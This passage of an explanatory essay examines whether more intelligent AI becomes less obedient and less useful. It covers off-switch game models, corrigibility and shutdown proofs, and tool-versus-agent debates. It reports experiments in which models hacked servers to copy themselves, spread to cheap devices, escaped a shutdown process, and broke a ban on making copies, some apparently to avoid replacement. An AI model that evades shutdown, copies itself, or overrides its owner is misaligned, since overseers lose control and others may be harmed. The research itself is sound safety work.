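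In another, less reassuring example from Mirsky, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. A lawyer who dismisses a correction may have a good reason, and changing her wording could alter the meaning of a contract. The guide dog's refusal is easier to defend because the dog can see a car that its handler can't, and stopping by mistake delays them only a few seconds.

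Mirsky recommends that researchers begin with settings in which the robot and the person fully share their objectives, define clearly where the robot may act by itself, and leave ultimate control with designers. These are sensible limits, but assuming shared objectives leaves out the conflict that makes a clever servant dangerous. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey by getting it to override its own safeguards, and that a surprising refusal may damage trust even if it turns out well.

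### Intelligence without agency

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by building machines that are intelligent but are not agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces his example of Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes. LessWrong's *Tool AI* explains that Google Maps shows the user a route but doesn't drive the car. Such a tool can still give bad advice, but it can't take the car somewhere else.

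The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a related model, in which many AI services each do a limited job and no single agent does everything. He doesn't think this eliminates the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum comment, quotes him as saying that he assumes concerns about agents are important.

The main objection is that agents, AI systems that act on their own, will be better at most jobs. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will be more intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than systems that leave every action to people. Human approval does take a lot of labor. If a machine proposes one step a second and a person takes a minute to check each step, it takes 60 people to keep up. Gwern also expects agents to learn better, because they can improve the way they learn.

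*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are deliberately building agents because users want them. It also claims that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not their makers intend it.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool could even recommend that it be made an agent. Someone might ask it for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act by itself. The person can reject the plan, but may find that hard if a competitor is likely to accept a similar one.

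Even if Gwern is right about performance, agents may not be more useful overall, since they may also do more harm or cost more to supervise. Buyers may ignore some of the harm if it falls on other people, so they could reasonably prefer agents for their own purposes even when tools would be better for society as a whole.

An undated forum comment, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, concludes that both sides were fairly wrong. AI systems had become much more general than supporters of tools expected, but they were still "extremely non-agentic". That description is now out of date, given how much research Anthropic says Claude leads. But if AI systems did gain a lot of general ability before they gained much agency, the two can be at least partly separated.

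Bengio and colleagues want to separate intelligence from agency, the pursuit of goals. Developers would train their proposed system, Scientist AI, to explain what it observes rather than to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Researchers could use the system to design experiments. It could also check an AI agent's proposed actions and block any that were too likely to cause harm.

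A prediction can affect events, as when a forecast influences an election. To avoid this, Scientist AI could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate, because it would bring the system closer to the single best solution to its training task. Yampolskiy predicts the opposite relationship.

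The proposal is a research plan, so nobody can yet check that expectation against a finished system. People could also use Scientist AI to build an intelligent agent. A user could ask it which of a thousand actions would be most likely to achieve some goal, carry out the best one and ask again, and a simple program could automate these steps. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could withhold answers that would influence the world unethically, but this safeguard works only if the people running the system keep it in place.

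The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that building robots that are like persons has little use. A warehouse owner wants a robot that moves boxes, and ambitions or feelings that people could hurt wouldn't make it better at that. Young Rossum reasons similarly in *R.U.R.*, though his successors start putting back what he left out. If designers could reliably follow Bryson's advice, they would avoid both the disloyal vizier and the mistreated slave. They would still have to worry about machines acting too fast or carrying out badly stated orders, since neither problem requires a machine to be like a person.

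## Mathematical models of obedience and usefulness

Wiener thought that complete intelligence rules out complete obedience, but he didn't say how much obedience a machine loses as it becomes more intelligent, or whether that loss leaves its owner worse off. Researchers can use mathematical models to answer both questions for simplified machines and owners. The best-known model builds on Russell's idea that a machine should be unsure what people want.

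### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know for certain what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can bypass the off switch and act at once. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

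Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability *p*, which is at least 0.5, and −10 otherwise. The human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. If the robot acts at once, the average result is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).

If it waits, the human allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the average result is

10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).

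Waiting is at least as good as acting if *e*, the chance that the human is wrong, is no greater than 1 − *p*, the chance that the action is bad. The robot should therefore defer as long as the human is no more likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Robot's confidence (*p*) | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human errs 10% of the time | Highest human error rate at which the robot waits |
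|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

If the human never errs, the robot has a reason to wait for her decision unless it is completely certain that its action is good. She will stop it only if the action is bad, and the robot aims to avoid bad actions. A robot that is already certain has nothing to learn from her, so it should override her if there is any chance that she will stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it has to do, and it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch it off.

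They also give a formula for cases in which the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

σ²*R* − |μ|*C*,

where *R* measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Doubt strengthens the incentive, but only if her decisions depend on whether the action is good. For a stroke of lightning that happens to switch the robot off, *R* is zero, so the robot would have every reason to protect itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

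#### What the game implies about intelligence

The robot's confidence is likely to rise with its intelligence, although the two are different. A robot that is better at working out what its owner wants will more often be nearly sure of it, so it will leave fewer decisions to her. When the robot is 95% sure and she errs 10% of the time, she does better if it acts, getting 9 on average instead of the 8.5 she gets if it waits. In the game, a more intelligent robot can therefore be less obedient and more useful, provided that it shares her aims and its confidence is justified.

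Intelligence could also make the robot more willing to wait. If it explained its plans well enough to cut her error rate from 10% to 2%, waiting would be worth 9.3, so it should wait even when it is 95% sure.

The result is different if the robot is confident but wrong. Suppose it estimates *p* at 95% when the true figure is 60%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot acts at once, expecting to deliver 9, but delivers only 2 on average. Waiting would have delivered 5. The robot cannot detect the mistake from its own calculation, and by acting at once it bypasses the human veto that would have limited the damage.

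Too much doubt also makes a robot less useful. If the true figure is 95% but the robot puts it at 60%, it will wait even for a human who errs 20% of the time, and deliver 7.5 instead of 9. Designers can't solve the problem by making robots as doubtful as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that extra doubt causes a greater loss when the robot has more actions to choose from, so oversight may reduce machines' usefulness more as they take on more complex decisions.

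They also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. A more capable robot would probably have more of these sources.

### When the human and the machine know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption, because a powerful AI system might know a lot that its owner doesn't. In one of their examples, an AI system helps a user delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The AI system doesn't know this, but it knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern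 code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always asks the user for permission but can't tell her whether its code is legacy or modern, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI system runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even an AI system that shares the aims of a perfectly rational user can have a reason to bypass her.

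In this example, the AI system has no reason to avoid asking if it can tell her which code it has. It asks every time, and she refuses the two losing combinations and accepts the others, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI system can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. An AI system that already knows everything the human knows never needs to defer.

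Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI system defer less. Consider a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI system always asks before running code. If she can see the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking, so when it does ask, she can infer that it has the other kind. Garber and colleagues show that letting the AI system send her a few more messages can have the same effect.

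A more intelligent machine will often know more than its owner, so on this model she should expect it to ask her less often, unless it can explain what it knows. How much she benefits from its independence still depends on whether they share the same aims. If an AI system runs code without a user's permission, she can't tell from that alone whether it is serving her well or ignoring her.

### Obedience and autonomy advantage

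In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot's uncertainty is simply given. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, let the robot learn what its owner wants from the orders she gives. They define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the average extra reward it obtains compared with following the order:

autonomy advantage = average of (reward from the robot's action − reward from the ordered action).

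This difference is zero whenever the robot obeys, so a blindly obedient robot adds nothing beyond the order given. It still does the work, such as fetching coffee so its owner doesn't have to, but it can't protect her from her own mistakes.

Suppose the owner gives the best possible order 80% of the time. The best action is worth 10, and following one of her mistaken orders is worth 4. A robot that always obeys delivers 8.8 on average. A robot that knows exactly what she wants delivers 10, so its autonomy advantage is 1.2. It follows her orders only when they are the best ones, so its obedience is 80%.

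Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that accurately learns its owner's preferences will, in the long run, obey an order only if it is the best one available, so the robot's obedience falls as it learns. They also prove that blind obedience is the best policy only if the owner never makes mistakes. An error-prone owner eventually gains more from an independent robot, but she has to wait longer for the benefit because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

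#### When the robot's model of preferences is wrong

These results assume that the robot can represent everything the owner cares about. In the simulations, each possible action has ten features, and the owner's preferences are the weights she gives them. Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a model with too few or too many features.

A robot whose model omits features its owner cares about is less obedient than it should be, and its autonomy advantage can become negative, which is called "rebellion regret". For example, a robot that books hotels might assume that its owner cares only about low prices and short distances. She orders a room in a more expensive hotel that is farther away because it is quiet. No weighting of price and distance would justify her choice, so the robot treats it as a mistake and books a cheaper, closer hotel that is noisy.

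Extra features do less harm than missing ones. A robot that also considers the colour of the curtains takes longer to learn that their colour doesn't matter to her. In the meantime it is more obedient than it needs to be, because it can imagine more reasons for her orders. It still does better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually gains the full advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model.

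They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that something is missing from its model. It obeys the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each one, it infers the owner's preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. If they often wouldn't, its model probably leaves something out, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. But it works only if the missing feature affects those early orders. If the owner's first ten trips are all to quiet towns, the robot may never discover that she dislikes noise.

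### Faults that survive an order to stop

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) applies a similar criticism to orders to shut down. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to count the −50 as +54.

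A robot with this fault takes the risky action even if the human orders it to shut down, because it believes the action is good in either case. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The remaining cases can't make up for this because none is worth more than 2, so the human would do better not to use the robot.

The robot would be worth using if it had an off switch that worked regardless of what the robot believed. The human could order the safe action and shut the robot down if it took the risky one. She would get 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot could find a way to act without passing through any state in which she could press the switch, a faulty robot would do so, and she would again expect a loss from using the robot.

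*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Milli and colleagues consider it a feature that such robots sometimes disobey, while Carey considers it a bug. They are mostly discussing different situations. A robot with a good model of its owner should sometimes overrule her, and an off switch is meant for cases where that model turns out to be bad.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat a request to shut down as a credible signal about what will happen if it carries on. This is plausible if the agent's picture of those preferences is roughly right. Carey's faulty robot also tries to serve its owner, but no request can convince it that the action is harmful, because the formula in its code doesn't allow for that possibility.

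*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the safety rewards rule out certain actions before the agent considers its task. The paper proves that if an agent can both shut down and tamper with its own reward, no single reward can make it meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every setting. Designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly, but that may be easier than specifying everything people want.

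### What shutdown on request guarantees

Even a machine that always stops when asked can do harm if nobody asks. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out three conditions that together make a machine safe to use:

- It is obedient, which here means that it shuts down completely whenever a person requests it.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, so that she requests a shutdown whenever she would expect letting it continue to be worse than stopping it.
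- It is cautious, which means that shutting it down would not, on average, leave her worse off than some neutral level.

They prove that a machine that meets all three conditions won't leave the person below that neutral level on average. Their main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could disobey by opening a new window after the user closes the old one. It could also steer the conversation so that she never wants to leave, which would make its perfect obedience worthless to her.

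The condition about caution closes another loophole, in which a machine makes itself so central to a city's electricity supply that stopping it would cause a blackout. A vigilant operator will then rightly leave it running, however badly it behaves. Hendrycks described a similar problem with agents that are hard to remove.

Carey and Everitt also prove that a person stays in control exactly when the machine is obedient and she is vigilant. Being in control here means that if her wishes changed, in any way that didn't make her less vigilant, and she acted on the new ones, she would still do at least as well with the machine as by switching it off. A machine that merely predicts her wishes can fail this test. It might manipulate and disobey her but still stop whenever stopping is good for her. If she then came to want obedience, she would be worse off than if she had switched it off.

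The guarantee doesn't ensure that the machine is useful. A person who always shuts the machine down counts as vigilant but gets no work out of it. The guarantee also doesn't rule out all manipulation. A machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and they might still be better off on balance.

Greater intelligence could make vigilance easier or harder to achieve, because a more capable machine could better explain to its user what it is about to do, or mislead her more effectively. The definitions of vigilance and caution also refer to what the person truly wants. As Carey and Everitt admit, designers who could write that down would have little need for instructions, so in practice they would have to rely on approximations.

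### How the person could become the instrument

Vigilance takes skill, and people may lose skill by relying on machines. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models this with two quantities between 0 and 1. Competence, *c*, is how well a person performs without the tool. Reliance, *x*, is the share of steps that she hands over to it. Competence changes at the rate

*r*(1 − *x*)(*T* − *c*) − μ*xc*.

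Here *r* is how fast she learns from the steps she does herself, and μ is how fast her skill fades because of the steps she hands over. *T* is the tool's transparency, the share of its workings she could reconstruct in her head. A map is highly transparent, but satellite navigation is not, because she can't see how it chooses the route.

If reliance stayed fixed, competence would settle at the level where learning balances fading. With Krakauer's baseline values (*r* = 1, μ = 1.2, *T* = 1), a person would keep about 88% of full competence after handing over a tenth of the steps, about 45% after handing over half, and about 8% after handing over nine-tenths.

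But in a second equation, reliance rises when the tool is easily available and competence has fallen below a threshold. Less skill then leads to more reliance, which further reduces skill. As a result, two people with the same tool can end up differently, one skilled and the other dependent. A well-trained person keeps her skill until the tool's availability reaches about 87% of the maximum, while someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent at about 38%. Once the trained person has lost her skill, availability has to fall to about 38% before she recovers it.

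Krakauer then considers who chooses the goal. He predicts that the tool will take over this role if three things are true:

1. The person is uncertain what the goal is.
2. The tool is at least as good as she is at remembering things and carrying out operations.
3. The tool is better than she is at working out the goal and choosing steps towards it.

The tool then becomes the agent and uses the person as its instrument. As in Butler's letter, this can happen without a revolt. The person can't easily take the role back, because she would have to learn the tool's way of choosing goals and methods, which may be far too large for anyone to keep in mind.

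This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Krakauer treats the person and the tool as interchangeable, except that one holds the goal. He also assumes that control goes to whichever would reach the goal sooner, so the handover follows almost directly from the three conditions. In reality, an owner can keep a decision for herself even if a machine would make it faster. The model also assumes there is a goal to find. When a couple can't decide whether to have a child, there may be no fact for a better calculator to discover, and many people would want to make that choice themselves.

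The thresholds of 38% and 87% come from the chosen parameter values, not from measurements. Krakauer grades the evidence for ten parts of his model. He finds good support for the claim that people lose skills they don't use, and rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. He does not grade the evidence for the takeover of goals.

A person's skill still affects whether a robot obeys her. In the off-switch game, a person who loses skill makes more mistakes when deciding whether to stop the robot. A robot that is 90% sure its action would help her will wait for her decision if she errs 5% of the time, but not if she errs 15% of the time. She could therefore lose control of a robot that shares her aims, even if the robot hasn't changed.

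### A calculation of usefulness

None of these models puts a figure on a machine's overall usefulness. Suppose a machine does a job worth *v* if it acts as intended, which happens with probability *q*. Otherwise it causes harm *h*. If supervision costs *s*, its usefulness is

*vq* − *h*(1 − *q*) − *s*.

The probability *q* differs from obedience, because a robot that refuses a mistaken order may be doing what its owner intends. The following example uses invented figures to compare a simple robot, A, with a more intelligent one, B.

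| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Value when it acts as intended | 100 | 300 |
| Chance that it acts as intended | 99% | 90% |
| Harm when it doesn't | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cost of supervision | 5 | 30 |
| Usefulness | 92 | 40 |

B's successes are worth three times as much as A's, but it is less than half as useful. If B acted as intended 98% of the time, its usefulness would rise to 224. It overtakes A when

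*q* = (92 + 2,000 + 30) / (300 + 2,000) ≈ 92.3%.

So B can be considerably less reliable than A and still be more useful, but small changes in reliability matter much more for B. Each percentage point of reliability is worth 23 for B and only 3 for A, so B's owner can reasonably spend much more on tests and supervision. Paying another 60 to raise B's reliability from 90% to 95% would increase its usefulness by a net 55.

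The calculation counts all harm, whoever suffers it. If B's owner bears only a tenth of the harm, B at 90% is worth 220 to the owner and A is worth 93.8. The owner will choose B, although A is more useful when all harm is counted.

Averages can also mislead when failures are rare and very large. An owner who would be ruined by a single loss of 2,000 might prefer A even if B did better on average. And if nobody could recover from the harm, no number of successful jobs would make up for it.

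Greater intelligence makes a robot less useful only if its drawbacks outweigh the extra value of the robot's work. Those drawbacks can be less reliable behaviour, more harm when something goes wrong, or a need for more supervision. Usefulness can fall even if reliability doesn't. If B were as reliable as A, at 99%, it would still be less useful if each failure did more than 17,500 of harm. A less reliable robot can also be more useful, as B is at 95%.

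The off-switch game and the work of Milli and colleagues show that disobedience doesn't always make a machine less useful. It does when the machine's aims differ from its owner's, or when the machine is overconfident and its owner can't correct it. Researchers can test whether AI systems become less reliable as they become more capable, but estimating the harm from a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet is much harder.

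## Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves, and whether they do so unasked

The harm from uncontrolled self-copying is hard to estimate because nobody knows how often an AI system would attempt it or how far it would get. Researchers measure capability by telling AI systems to copy themselves, and propensity by giving them other tasks and watching whether they make copies anyway.

To copy itself, a language model has to move its weights, its instructions and its harness (the program that lets it run commands) to another computer, then get the copy running.

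### Copying to order

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China tested whether two models with public weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves. Meta's model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. The models made their own plans and cleared obstacles, such as by shutting down conflicting programs or restarting the computer. In a scenario called "shutdown avoidance", the researchers had set the model up to copy itself if it detected a coming shutdown, so copying itself there would not show a will to live. The success rates are also uncertain because each model had only ten trials. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 76%.

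*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Fudan team found in 2025 that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. In one test cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a fairly small model succeeded 70% of the time, but it already had access to the computer it was moving to, so it only had to install itself there.

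*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, split self-copying into four parts. It tested whether models could obtain computing power and other resources, extract their weights from storage, install copies of themselves, and keep those copies running. None of the seven leading models tested could do all four. They dealt well with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to install copies and keep their access.

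On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. The institute points out that success on the parts doesn't guarantee success on the whole. If a model completes each of eight steps 90% of the time and failures are independent, it will complete all eight only 43% of the time.

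Another benchmark, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), gives a model separate grades for making copies of itself and for keeping those copies running on different computers.

### Palisade's full sequence

Air and his or her colleagues at Palisade Research put the parts together in May 2026. They told each model to break into a server that had one deliberate weakness and no defences, and then to install a working language model there. These are the results for most of the models they tested:

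| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
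| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% across nine months of model releases. The Qwen models in the table copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models run on their makers' computers and can't reach their own weights. They installed Qwen3.5-122B, a public model from Alibaba, instead, so the 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can reproduce a different model. Any further spread would depend on Qwen's skill, and Qwen succeeded in only 19% of its own runs.

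Refusals complicate the comparison because they reflect what a model tends to do, not what it can do. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, although the researchers had ordered it to proceed and sometimes described the task as a security exercise or as research. Excluding refusals gives a better estimate of its ability, while counting them as failures gives a better idea of what would happen if someone simply gave it the order. A determined person could, however, keep rewording the order until it complied.

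The researchers also ran a longer chain on rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the next computer, installed itself and passed on the prompt, and its copies did the same. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, it was running on all four computers. This is self-copying in von Neumann's full sense. In most successful runs across the study, the copy carried its own weights and needed only a computer and power. Sometimes the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead, which would give the website's owner a chance to stop it.

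Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the researchers told the models to replicate and pointed them at intentionally vulnerable systems. Telling the models to replicate doesn't weaken the evidence about capability, since a criminal could give the same order. But the use of vulnerable systems limits that evidence, because the success rates may be much lower on well-defended computers.

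If each attempt at self-copying succeeds with probability *p*, and a copy makes *k* attempts before someone removes it, it makes *kp* new copies on average. The number of copies grows only if *kp* is greater than 1. A copy with a 33% success rate therefore needs at least four attempts, one with 19% needs six, and one with 6% needs 17. Defenders can stop the growth by removing copies quickly, even if they can't prevent every break-in.

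*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, into an isolated virtual network. Its attacks often failed, but the copies kept attacking difficult machines until one got in. The worm's language model needed only a single graphics chip, the kind of processor that runs most AI systems.

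According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 safety rules dropped self-copying from the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

### Spreading to cheap devices

Palisade's models needed expensive graphics chips, which limits where copies can run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether small models could replicate on household devices. They concluded that such models might be only months away from copying themselves onto smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

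The researchers tested parts of the process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters (another name for weights) set up a working AI system on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. This model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. If making a copy took 100,000 tokens of output, the model would need about three days and another 15 boxes to run the copy on.

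The spreading test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The best performer, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No other public model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

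GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself, however. It has 744 billion parameters, far too many for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. None of the models that could do the whole job were small enough to fit on the devices.

This seems to conflict with Palisade's result, in which Qwen3.6-27B, a small model, completed a chain. The targets probably explain the difference. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to servers with powerful graphics chips, where it is easier to run a language model than on a television box with 4 gigabytes of memory.

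#### What the critics say

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline claimed. He said that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

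He is right about the headline, because a large model that installs a small one isn't copying itself. His other points matter less for capability. A person who wanted to spread such a program would also launch it and tell it to spread. On passwords, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman themselves call their result an upper bound on real-world success. But many real devices are poorly protected. Kimwolf, a malicious program without AI, infected more than two million, most of them Android television boxes.

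Large files are another obstacle, since an unusual transfer may attract attention. GLM-5.2 is more than a terabyte and would take about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A 26-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter would take about 17 minutes. Small models would therefore be easier to copy unnoticed, as well as easier to run.

#### Notes to later copies

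When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a working system rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Selection could act on these inherited improvements, and testing a single copy may underestimate what a line of copies could learn to do.

#### Whether small models have caught up

Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Palisade's results make rapid improvement plausible. Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of parameters, produced one in 4 of 31 runs.

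In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) still described the danger as theoretical, relying on the October study's finding that capable models were too large for the devices. By that account, the forecast hadn't yet come true, but its deadline hadn't passed. Even if a small model matched GLM-5.2, it would have done so in a simplified test and would still have to copy itself onto real devices.

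If that happened, the speed of the response could decide the outcome. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. La Nouvelle Tribune cites the case of Mirai, an earlier program that infected household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notification. If removal proceeds at a constant rate, the first figure is enough to hold back a population with a doubling time of

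14 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.08) ≈ 3.8 days.

Based on the 74% figure, quarantine would hold back a program that doubles every 7.2 days. It could therefore contain one that doubled once a week, but not one that doubled every two days, unless providers acted faster than they did against Mirai. An AI program might also be harder to remove, since it could respond to the defenders.

### Reproduction without copying files

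A model can also reproduce by training a new one. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested three methods on small models. A model could write out a "genome" from which its offspring was trained, copy its weights with random changes, or teach a new model with examples of its own output. Small models could reproduce and evolve, though a model could also reduce its rate of random change to zero, which would limit its evolution. Hintze found that replicating by teaching offspring was still technically and economically infeasible for large language models. For large models, then, copying the existing files is still much easier.

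### Copying that nobody ordered

A test of propensity needs a system that can make copies and has some reason to, but has not been told to. Zhang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, put AI agents in charge of a service on a cluster of computers. In one task, the service received too many requests, and the agent had to take "appropriate measures" to reduce the load. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Neither set of instructions mentioned making copies.

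The researchers ran each task ten times per model. They define the overuse rate as the share of runs in which an agent made more copies than the task required. In the shutdown task, they also recorded escapes, in which the agent set up a separate installation of itself that the shutdown process didn't control.

| Model | Load task: runs with too many copies | Shutdown task: runs with too many copies | Shutdown task: escapes |
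|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than half of the 21 models they tested had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying. The table shows that the results also depended heavily on the situation. Qwen2.5-72B always made too many copies under load and never did so in the shutdown task, while Claude Sonnet 4 did nearly the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4 would have looked entirely safe on this measure if it had been tested only under normal load.

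The overuse rate also doesn't show how many copies were made, so an owner who saw only that rate might think the problem was minor. Only one of GPT-4o's ten runs under load counted as overuse, but the ten runs together produced 38 copies, and that one run probably made more than ten of them.

All of these models could make copies, and Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both did so in every run of the load task. A capability test would have given both a perfect score, even though Claude Sonnet 4 made an average of two new copies per run before stopping and Qwen2.5-72B made between six and seven.

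#### How far the copying was unasked

In both tasks, making copies was an ordinary way to do the job. Engineers routinely run more copies of a service when it gets busy, and an agent that took "appropriate measures" by adding copies was doing roughly what its instructions implied. Making six copies when two would do is wasteful, but managers make the same kind of mistake when they hire too many temporary staff for a busy season. The commercial models also ran outside the cluster, so they copied only the program that called the model, not the model's weights.

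The escapes are more worrying, because the agents got round a process meant to limit them. But their instructions made continuous service their main task and included a warning that existing services might be scaled down. Like Russell's coffee robot, they had a reason to escape even if they cared only about their task.

A variant of the load task gives clearer evidence because its instructions forbade agents to consume any of the cluster's resources, which ruled out new copies. Under this ban, o4-mini made copies in two runs, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making them. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their results show that Claude Sonnet 4 still broke the rule by making copies in all ten runs, although it did not overuse copies by their measure.

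They then added a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. With the warning, o4-mini made a copy in three of ten runs, up from two, and made too many copies in two runs, up from none. They describe this as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints to preserve itself. The change is too small to support that, since a difference of one or two runs in ten could easily be due to chance.

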